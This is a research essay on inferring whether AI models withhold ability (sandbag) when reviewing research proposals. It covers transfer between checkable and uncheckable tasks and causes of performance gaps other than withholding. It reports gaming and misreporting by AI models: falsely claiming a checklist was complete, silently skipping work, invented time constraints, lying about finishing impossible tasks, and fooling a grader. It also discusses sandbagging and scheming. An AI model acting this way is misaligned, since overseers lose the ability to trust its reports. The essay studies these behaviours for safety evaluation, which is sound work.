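Reviews show a similar pattern. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and programme committee members from a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria and rated them more thorough. Yet 49.4 percent agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0 percent disagreed.

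*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using language models to review proposals. The most elaborate imitated a panel of experts with different personas and used a lot of computing power, but it did no better than reading the proposal in a single pass. Reviewing the proposal section by section worked significantly better than either.

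Effort is also easy to fake, and training that rewards a convincing appearance may teach a model to fake it. A long list of alternatives considered is therefore only weak evidence that the reviews can be trusted, though a sudden drop in effort on one subject is still a reason to look at them more closely.

### Checkable parts inside the work

A review that nobody can grade as a whole may still contain a calculation, a citation or a piece of code that somebody can check. In the example, the checkable part is the claim that nine in ten flagged answers will be lies. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are lies, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest answers, which is 495. So 90 of the 585 flagged answers are lies, or about 15 percent.

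If the model almost never makes this mistake in a statistics test, making it in a review is stronger evidence of withheld ability than a poor ranking or a lack of visible effort. Identifying the mistake doesn't depend on an expert's taste, or on deciding whether the review is good or the proposal deserves money. The evaluator also needs to assume much less about how far the two tasks rely on the same abilities. Doing well at statistics may not make a model a good judge of research, but a model that can do this calculation in a test can presumably do it in a review.

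One error could be carelessness, so the evaluator should check many calculations. A model that gets 99 of 100 such problems right in a test should average 0.2 errors in 20 calculations. If it makes five, something about the reviews is lowering its performance. The cause might be their length, or that nobody asked for a calculation. The evaluator can test this by putting the same numbers into a proposal of the same length about a spam filter. If the model gets them right in the spam filter proposal but wrong in the safety proposal, length and format are poor explanations.

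Evaluators can also make part of a task checkable by planting flaws. Thorne and colleagues altered six proposals to EPSRC, a British research funder, in ways that damaged one of six qualities, including the budget, the timeline and the clarity of the writing. They could then check whether each system's review identified the damage. Detection depended heavily on the type of flaw, and all the systems missed most of the clarity problems. Such results would show which flaws models normally miss, so an evaluator would have little reason to suspect withholding when a model misses an unclear paragraph, but more when it misses a flaw that similar models nearly always catch.

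Checking the parts can also reveal problems that don't show up in a ranking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists judged individual criticisms as well as whole reviews. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the human ones, but their points were less often correct. This was true even of GPT-5.2, whose reviews did so well overall against the best human ones.

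In that study, though, experts still had to decide which criticisms were correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same when people split other hard research tasks into smaller ones, since some of the pieces will still require judgement. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. A withholding model could also leave little evidence by writing vague reviews without calculations or by making only the mistakes a weaker model would make. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors searched one underperforming model's transcripts for implausible or inconsistent mistakes and found nothing suspicious.

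The parts that anyone can check are also rarely the most important. Correcting the figure from 90 percent to 15 percent shows that the detector would raise many false alarms. Whether the study is still worth funding depends on what else the money could pay for and how much a better detector would help, and the review has no calculation that settles either question.

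## How much ability carries over to tasks that cannot be checked?

An evaluator can confirm that the reviewing model knows how to calculate a false-alarm rate. The more closely skill at judging research correlates with skill at calculating, programming and other work that has right answers, the stronger the reason to expect that the model can also tell whether the lie-detector study deserves its funding. Researchers have measured correlations between many abilities in AI models, but only using tasks that can be scored.

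### A simple model of transfer

Suppose that a model's score on any task has three parts:

score on task i = wᵢ × general ability + ability specific to task i + noise

The weight wᵢ measures how strongly the task draws on general ability. Noise covers luck, ambiguous questions and grading errors. To compare tasks with different units, statisticians standardise the scores. They subtract the average for a group of models and divide by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. An average model then scores 0. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores 2 is better than about 98 percent of the group.

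If the task-specific abilities and the noise are unrelated from one task to the next, the correlation r between two tasks is the product of their weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. An evaluator who knows r can predict the second score from the first:

predicted second score = r × first score

typical distance of the real score from the prediction = √(1 − r²)

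The table applies these formulas to a model that scores 2 on the first task.

| Correlation r | Predicted second score | Residual spread √(1 − r²) | Range containing 95 percent of such models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 1.3 to 2.5 |

The score predicted for a second task is always closer to the average than the score on the first, because an outstanding score partly reflects luck and skills that don't carry over. An evaluator should therefore expect a model that is brilliant at statistics to be somewhat less brilliant at reviewing, even if it is trying its best.

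The residual spread also shrinks slowly. A correlation of 0.8 is strong by most standards, yet the spread is still 60 percent of what it would be if the evaluator knew nothing about the first task. Suppose the model that scores 2 on statistics writes only average reviews. That would be unremarkable if r were 0.5, rare if it were 0.8, and almost unheard of if it were 0.95. (How strongly such a gap points to withholding also depends on how common withholding is.)

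Noisy grading limits how high r can be. If two experts' grades for the same reviews correlate at only 0.6, one expert's grades can't correlate with anything else at more than about √0.6, or 0.77, even when the underlying abilities match perfectly. Averaging the grades of five such experts raises the limit to about 0.94, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all five share.

### How closely abilities go together in AI models

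Early studies agreed that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, but they disagreed about how many separate abilities explain the scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. They then used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden abilities that could produce the observed correlations, and found three: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82 percent of the variation in scores. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22.

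Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and the statistical fit poor. An expert had labelled each task in advance with the ability it seemed to need, but the two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning were only weakly related to the reasoning factor. The results still suggest that a proxy task may not need the same ability as the task it stands in for, even if it appears to.

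Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent. Ilić and Gignac caution that their tests covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests do, which may have inflated the general factor.

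The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. The lowest was between two sets of questions drawn from the same elementary mathematics test. Both sets were short, and the models averaged only 33 and 31 percent on them, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A proxy task can therefore be a poor predictor simply because it is too short or too hard to separate good models from bad ones.

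*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is the study closest to what an evaluator of proposal reviews wants to do. Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three captured about 97 percent. They then used the components to predict how well models would do on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. A formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, which is evidence that simple tests can be used to predict a lot about how well a model does complicated work.

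The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling sets of tests that cover most of human intelligence, but nobody has yet done the same for AI.

### A second component that separates model families

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind an earlier version with 39 benchmarks. The first principal component captured about half of the variation in scores, less than in Ruan and colleagues' data. This component gave similar positive weights to very different benchmarks, including science questions, programming and games.

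The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office work as agents but poor at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's author thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on programming agents.

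A model's developer therefore matters when predicting its scores. Claude models of that period were typically strong at programming and weaker at advanced mathematics, so comparing one of them with the average of all models would have made an ordinary difference look like a shortfall.

Epoch AI's author also offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world.

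If a deep general ability exists, a model that is excellent at mathematics and programming probably has a lot of it, and should be able to use it on tasks that cannot be checked, such as reviewing. If ability instead depends on what the developer has worked on, a developer that has not worked on reviewing should not expect the model to be good at it. That lack of work would be enough to explain the model's weak reviews.

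### Why a correlation can be misleading

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates this figure. One of its data series runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who use factor analysis or Ruan and colleagues' method end up mistaking model size for an ability.

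An evaluator usually wants to compare a new model with its closest rivals, which are all large and recent. Suppose r is 0.8 across all models, and the leading models' scores on the first task are half as spread out as those of the whole group. The correlation among the leading models is then about 0.55, and the residual spread rises from 0.60 of the spread across all models to 0.83 of the spread among the leading ones. A prediction that can separate a leading model from a primitive one may therefore be nearly useless for separating two leading models.

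An evaluator who ranks the model's work among that of human specialists needs to know how closely the two abilities are related in people, where correlations tend to be lower. But people's abilities may be a poor guide to a model's. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models and people adapted versions of three psychological tests. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already ruled out. People mainly struggled to remember their earlier moves, while models struggled to use the full record of moves they were given.

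In the same experiments, presentation alone changed some scores greatly. When the box task showed the boxes only as an image, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1. Adding a text description with no new information about the state of the game raised its score to 0.989. On a pattern-completion test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.560 when choosing from a list of answers and 0.385 when writing its own, while GPT-5 did slightly better when writing. Haznitrama and colleagues also confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models, so a strong general factor does not prevent large differences on particular tasks. Proposal reviews are free-form writing, so the format of a multiple-choice proxy task could by itself mislead an evaluator.

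### Does training on checkable tasks improve other work?

Training experiments can show whether getting better at one task makes a model better at another, while correlations show only which models tend to be good at both. These experiments bear directly on the choice between the deep and contingent worlds, because developers train current models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

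Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics did not show matching gains on other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks better than models fine-tuned on written solutions.

To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. One learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

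| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved programming and science but barely improved instruction following. Imitation improved science and planning but worsened programming and instruction following.

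To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues divided a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning model, they report 79.6 percent on other reasoning tasks and 29.3 percent on tasks that need little reasoning. The 79.6 percent figure depends mostly on the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. Without that test, the ratio calculated from the published scores is about 15 percent.

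The planning gain may not reflect much new ability either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, began with the same model but measured its planning score before training as 54.3 percent, compared with 10.7 percent in the earlier study. The untrained model probably did badly in the earlier study partly because of how it answered, and training on mathematics fixed that.

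Cheng and colleagues used the same source of mathematics problems and added a second starting model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning improved both models' mathematics. Across 14 other benchmarks, Qwen's scores rose on eight and fell on six, while Gemma's rose on four and fell on ten. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training further improved its programming but left it worse at following instructions than training on mathematics alone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training subject does not reliably predict results elsewhere.

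Gemma's mathematics had improved much less than Qwen's, so Gemma had less improvement to carry over. The results show that the amount carried over can differ between models trained on the same problems. Both models are small by current standards, and leading developers train on a far wider range of tasks, so the results do not establish how much a leading model's research judgement improves when its mathematics does.

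Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on how a model chooses its approach to a problem. They compared 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training made the model favour some approaches over others. They then built a simplified mathematical model of this process. With a single training problem, it gives:

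change in log-odds on the new problem = c × change in log-odds on the training problem

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model picks one of the approaches that training rewards. The number c measures how similar the training problem and the new problem are in the model's internal representation. If p starts at 20 percent on both problems, c is 0.5, and training raises p to 80 percent on the training problem, then p rises to 50 percent on the new one.

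The change helps only if the favoured approaches work on the new problem. Training on mathematics might make a model more likely to look for a quantity it can calculate. That would help it identify the false-alarm problem in the lie-detector proposal, but might make it less likely to address whether anybody needs the detector.

Training on other subjects can also improve a model's mathematics. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for reasoning that makes it more confident in a known correct answer. The researchers removed all the mathematics from the training data, and the model still improved on mathematics tests. This favours the deep explanation, although the training questions all had reference answers, which proposal reviews lack.

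The correlation does not capture how these results affect the prediction. Suppose a developer's training raises a model's mathematics score by one standard deviation but does not improve its reviewing. If r is 0.8, the predicted reviewing score rises by 0.8 standard deviations while the real one stays the same. The model now falls 0.8 further below the prediction, which is more than the residual standard deviation of 0.6, even though it has withheld nothing. An evaluator should therefore be most careful with proxy tasks that developers train on directly, although a model is also most likely to show its full ability on those tasks.

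### Where measurement stops

Nobody has measured how well performance on any checkable task predicts performance on an uncheckable one, because uncheckable tasks have no reliable scores. An evaluator who applies a figure of 0.73 or 0.8 to proposal reviews is assuming that reviews behave like the benchmark tasks.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent by using weaker models' scores on the agent tasks to estimate how much weight to give each component. An evaluator who has excellent benchmark data but no scored reviews cannot estimate those weights.

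Expert ratings may seem to fill the gap, since an evaluator can correlate them with anything. Suppose a statistics test correlates with experts' ratings of reviews at a = 0.8, and the ratings correlate with the real quality of the reviews at b = 0.6. The correlation between the statistics test and real quality must then lie between these limits:

a × b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here both terms equal 0.48, so the correlation could be anything from 0 to 0.96. The statistics test might predict only the part of the ratings that reflects things other than quality, such as a confident and technical style. The evaluator also does not know that b is 0.6, because measuring b would require knowing the real quality.

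Benchmarks are also an unusual selection of tasks. People build them from questions that have answers, which also makes it possible for developers to train on similar questions. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation with a task unlike any benchmark may be lower still, but nobody knows by how much. The "Claudiness" analysis suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them.

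### Reasons to expect ability to carry over

Carlsmith's example of relativity suggests that a task can require the same kind of thinking whether or not anyone can check the result. If a model reasons well across dozens of unrelated benchmarks, it would be odd for that ability to stop exactly at the point where humans can no longer grade the work.

The argument is strongest when the proxy task closely resembles the uncheckable one. For example, Bowkis and colleagues pair designing a new honesty test with predicting the results of existing ones. Both require an understanding of what drives a model's behaviour. They also discuss combining many pieces of evidence that may share a hidden flaw, such as ten studies that rest on the same doubtful theory. To measure that ability, they suggest testing how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events.

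A proxy can closely resemble the task it stands in for and still measure the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if existing honesty tests do not measure honesty, a model can learn to predict their results perfectly and still be unable to detect dishonesty. A proxy that tracks research ability on today's problems may also stop doing so when agents move on to new kinds of problem.

Weak-to-strong training, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, is an example of a proxy built very close to its target. The target is an open problem in alignment: how people can train models that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by letting a weak model supervise a stronger one on questions with known answers. They then measure the "performance gap recovered":

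(strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model can reach 90 with correct answers to learn from. If the strong model reaches 81 under weak supervision, the method recovers 70 percent of the gap. Bowkis and colleagues cite work in which AI agents do the research and try to raise such a measure.

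An agent that raises this number has to think of methods, write code, run experiments and work out why some of them failed. This is real alignment research, so success is much better evidence of research ability than a mathematics score. If the same agent produced feeble ideas for a similar problem that had no score, an evaluator would have good reason to ask why.

Even here, people chose the problem and the measure. Bowkis and colleagues leave people to judge whether the agents have improved the property that matters or only the score, and whether the results will hold outside the experiment. A high score does not show that the agent could make those judgements. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to invent their own measures eventually, and think those measures are more likely to contain flaws that people miss. An agent's success on a measure it designed would be a less reliable proxy.

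### Reasons for doubt

Choosing what to work on is the part of research that proxy tasks test least, because nearly every benchmark uses problems that somebody has already chosen. Bowkis and colleagues count this choice among the important tasks that people supervise badly, because it requires judging whether each line of research is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough. In the factor model, choosing problems may have a low weight on general ability and a large task-specific part, in which case a high mathematics score would predict little about how well a model chooses them.

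The history of science suggests that people can have strong technical skill but poor research judgement. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, without supporting evidence. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Some of these physicists were superb mathematicians, and no test of their mathematics would have revealed the mistake.

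Training may widen this difference in AI models. A model receives very many accurate rewards for mathematics and programming. For research judgement it receives no reward, or one based on what looks good to people, which can teach it to produce work that looks good instead of teaching it good judgement. A person who had solved a million graded problems but never learned how their research ideas turned out would probably have similarly uneven abilities.

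The fact that models write well is weak evidence that ability carries over from mathematics to tasks that people judge badly. Some people expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to produce good performance on everything else, and they cite writing as an example because it has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on those judgements directly.

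### Estimating the correlation indirectly

Specialists can check some tasks that most people cannot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using these as stand-ins for uncheckable tasks, with the specialists' verdicts as the correct answers. An evaluator could take a field where specialists are reliable, have them grade many models' reviews, and see how well the usual proxy tasks predict the grades. They also propose comparing training proxies on research problems that were solved after a model's knowledge cutoff. If mathematics scores predicted success on those problems poorly and forecasts of experimental results predicted it well, the evaluator would know to prefer the forecasts as a proxy.

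Such a study would need many models. With 30 models and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The residual spread could then be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.78. A score two typical deviations below the prediction with a spread of 0.44 would be only a little more than one below it with a spread of 0.78. The models would also have to be similar in age and size to the model under suspicion, and few laboratories have access to 30 such models.

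## What besides withholding produces the same gap?

Even with a well-estimated correlation, an evaluator learns only that a model's reviews are worse than its statistics scores predict. The last step in inferring withheld ability is to rule out other causes. The model may never have had good training in reviewing, or its training may have rewarded reviews that only looked good. The prompt or tools may suit statistics better. The model may have left out part of the review without saying so, or the experts may grade reviews more harshly than statistics answers are graded.

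### Too little good training

A model trained with many reliable rewards for mathematics but few for research judgement may review badly even if it tries as hard as it can.

Such a model should also struggle with checkable tasks that need the missing skill. If it can't tell a strong design from a weak one, it should do badly when an evaluator shows it pairs of finished studies and asks which study in each pair produced a clear result. A withholding model would have to fail that test on purpose, and developers could try to train the failure away.

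Another clue is how many good examples a model needs in training. A few often restore a hidden ability, whereas a model usually needs many to learn a skill it lacks. This clue is less reliable for reviewing, because the password-locked models' critiques recovered poorly.

### Reward for looking good

Developers do train models on open-ended work, but then a person or another model has to act as the grader. A grader who can't tell a careful review from one that merely sounds careful gives both the same reward, and sounding careful takes less effort. Suppose that training also penalises long answers slightly:

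average reward = chance that the grader accepts the answer − penalty for length

Suppose training gives 1 point for an accepted answer, then subtracts 0.20 if the answer is thorough or 0.05 if it is a shortcut that looks complete. A thorough answer is accepted 90 percent of the time, so it averages 0.70 points. On a programming task, automatic tests accept the shortcut 10 percent of the time, so it averages 0.05. On a proposal review, a hurried grader accepts the shortcut 85 percent of the time, so it averages 0.80, more than the thorough answer. Training then makes the model thorough at programming and superficial at reviewing, without anybody intending it.

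Ryan Greenblatt describes such behaviour in detail in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, often with agents that ran on their own for a long time. The models oversold their work, played down problems or left them out, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mainly on harder or larger tasks, on tasks unlike ordinary software engineering, and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

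When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. It typically skipped harder parts that a program could not easily check. When a reviewing model pointed out an omission, Opus sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. Greenblatt then set up the software so that Opus could stop only after stating that it had completed a checklist, but Opus sometimes stated this when it had not.

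Another of his cases is closer to reviewing. AI agents had built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but their first version gave away the answer to one step. When Greenblatt asked the model to show him some of the data, it presented a tidy sample and mentioned no fault. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the fault at once.

Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He suspects that habits and motivated reasoning produce most of it, and does not think it reflects intentional sabotage or a coherent hidden goal. He also finds that models "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks, and expects this to have partly separate causes.

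All this comes from one researcher's experience with unusually demanding work, and he acknowledges that many of his examples could reflect a lack of ability instead. Both models now have successors. For comparable work, Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would fade greatly within a year, or at least stop being a major obstacle. He thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, and reviewing proposals is one of those.

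A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes training language models on a word game in which pairs of words had to appear together in a common phrase. The models learned to fool the scoring model by claiming that their phrases were very common, even when they weren't. Their written reasoning usually did not mention the trick, so an evaluator could not count on finding it there.

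### Are such models scheming?

A commenter who works at an AI company accepted much of Greenblatt's description, including that models "underperform their potential" on work that is hard to evaluate, but he attributed this to simple learned habits. He thought current models do not scheme, meaning that they do not strategically subvert their training, audits or other oversight. He was very sceptical that they do so undetected, and thought anyone who believed it should be trying hard to produce evidence. Greenblatt agreed that current models are very unlikely to be scheming, but was less sure that none of them reason strategically about how to score well in training.

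Other commenters on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* were less reassured. One argued that developers have mostly trained models on short, self-contained tasks, so the absence of long-term hidden goals is weak evidence about models trained on longer tasks. Another thought Greenblatt was too charitable in blaming subconscious drives, since his examples also fit a model that does its best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. A third pointed to early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that had concealed mistakes. The company employee called one such example "terrifying" but doubted that the final version still behaved this way.

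These disagreements matter less for the inference than they might seem to. A model will produce weak reviews that look strong whether it carefully works out what a grader wants or cuts corners from habit, and neither behavior requires wanting to hold back safety research.

In another reply, Wei Dai distinguished a model that does not try very hard from one that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes. He suggested that the mistakes might be the more serious safety problem. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, whereas a model that tries and fails at hard alignment problems may produce solutions that look good to people and to the model itself.

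### When the gap does not show

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could contain undetected errors even if the AI agents doing it aren't scheming. They distinguish this from two other failures, in which the agents sabotage the research, or the agents and researchers find no solution and know they have failed. As an early sign of undetected errors, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples.

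Unnoticed errors make a shortfall harder to measure. Training for approval improves how reviews look, so it can raise a model's position in a blind ranking without making its reviews any better. A quick ranking may then miss a gap that appears only when someone spends a week checking every claim. Greenblatt noticed the same effect when he used other models as reviewers, because runs that cheated looked better but achieved less. A model that deliberately writes weak reviews would be more likely to look weak in both the quick ranking and the thorough check. So if the gap grows as checking becomes more thorough, training for approval is a more likely cause than withholding.

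Innocent errors can also look deliberate. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes unlike those of people, and imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and someone who knew how well the agent could program might suspect it of ruining the test on purpose. (Auditors have wrongly suspected benign models in controlled experiments too.)

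An evaluator can distinguish this explanation from withholding by changing the subject of the task while keeping it equally hard to check. A model that has learned to satisfy weak graders should cut corners on a marketing plan as readily as on an alignment proposal. A model that withholds effort so that safety research fails would cut corners on the marketing plan only to disguise what it was doing.

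### Does unused ability count as withheld ability?

Carlsmith's "no sandbagging" hypothesis is about whether developers can get a model to use its ability, whatever the model intends. In that broad sense, the model that showed Greenblatt a faulty dataset was sandbagging, because it could identify the fault but didn't. Greenblatt calls the wider problem an "underelicitation failure", meaning that the developers have not brought out ability the model has.

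It is much less clear whether the model did this on purpose. Greenblatt notes that when he asks a model whether it followed all its instructions, it typically says immediately that it did not. The model may have known all along that the work was incomplete, or the question may have made it check for the first time.

The first three steps of the inference can therefore correctly show that the reviewing model could do better without showing that it is holding back on purpose. The people relying on the reviews are worse off either way, but the remedies differ. Asking one more question or using a better grader may correct a habit, but a model with a goal to protect might answer the extra question and hold back somewhere else.

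Some models that learned to look good can't write better reviews. If training rewarded appearance from the start, the model may never have learned what makes a design strong. The dataset case shows unused ability because the model demonstrated it when asked one question. If a model responds to "are there any issues?" with five more vague worries, it may already be reviewing as well as it can.

### Prompts and tools

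A difference in the length of the work can produce the same gap. A statistics problem fits on a page, while a proposal may come with forty pages of text and twenty cited papers. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 was especially likely to leave work unfinished near the end of its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. This was much less of a problem with Opus 4.6, partly because its window held 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 200,000. If length causes the gap, the gap would shrink if the statistics problems were as long as the proposals.

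Instructions that help one model or task can harm another. A thorough exit checklist improved Opus 4.5's work, but Greenblatt had the impression that it made Opus 4.6's work worse overall, because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Giving a model a budget sometimes gave it an excuse to stop early. In the worst cases, his tailored prompts and extra reviews resolved about 80 percent of one problem and 50 percent of a related one.

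If a model reviews better after a change of prompt, that is strong evidence against a lack of skill, since a prompt can rarely teach a model to review. It is weaker evidence against withholding, because a model that holds back may also do better under pressure. Changes that put no pressure on the model are more informative. If the gap closes when the evaluator repairs a broken search tool or shortens the proposal, and does so for proposals about spam filters as well as lie detectors, withholding isn't needed to explain the gap.

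### Parts left out without a word

A model may skip part of a task that it treats as risky or not permitted, and submit the rest without mentioning the omission. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could switch between operations while waiting for results. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. He suspects that part of the reason was a reluctance to change existing tests, because training had punished that as a form of cheating. If so, a restriction that is useful against cheating led the model to leave this task unfinished.

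Scoring the parts of a task separately can reveal when caution causes the gap. Suppose a model reviewing a lie detector analyses the detector's statistics well but never discusses how a dishonest model might evade it. If the reviewing model writes a competent discussion after the evaluator says one is welcome, caution is a good explanation for the omission. A model that lacked the skill would still write a poor discussion, and permission would give a model trying to hinder the research no reason to change its behaviour.

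Removing the safety label cannot distinguish caution from withholding, because both can depend on the subject matter. This is one reason OpenAI's paired tests of GPT-6 Astra did not establish the motive.

Silent refusal, in which a model does less than it can and does not say so, meets a strict definition of withholding if the omission is deliberate. It can be called innocent only in the sense that the model is following a restriction, perhaps mistakenly, instead of protecting a goal of its own.

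### A higher standard for open-ended work

Different grading standards can produce the same gap. A correct answer to a statistics problem gets full marks even if it is dull, while experts compare a review with the best one they can imagine. The maintainers in METR's study were strict with human-written code too, so some of the gap between test results and expert judgments has nothing to do with AI.

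An evaluator can measure this by having the same experts grade unlabelled reviews by people whose statistics scores match the model's. If those people fall as far short as the model does, the standard explains the gap. If they do much better, something else must explain the difference, possibly their better training.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, documented a gap of this kind in enough detail to compare the explanations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on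 new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers.

The agents reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to work around a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most collaborators had predicted, since 9 of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of unresolvable errors. But both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

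A lack of research skill could explain much of the record. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the original authors' early ideas, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". It did not return to the search, although it had about 100 hours left.

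AI models can have trouble learning from failure or stop too soon even on tasks with clear scores, not just on work that nobody can check. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, failed to improve over 30 attempts at a complex board game despite keeping notes. They also cite an automatically scored agent benchmark on which someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

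Reward for looking good fits the evidence less well. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the logs. The agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results, and stated in their completion reports that their own reviews were still rejections. A model rewarded mainly for appearing successful would probably have kept the attractive claims. Some of their behaviour does fit this explanation. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected it. The agents also answered serious criticism by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers.

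The AI reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked data. This suggests that the model could recognise weaknesses it did not repair. The evidence is limited because the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it might have rejected any draft regardless of quality. Noticing that a dataset is too small is also easier than thinking of a better experiment.

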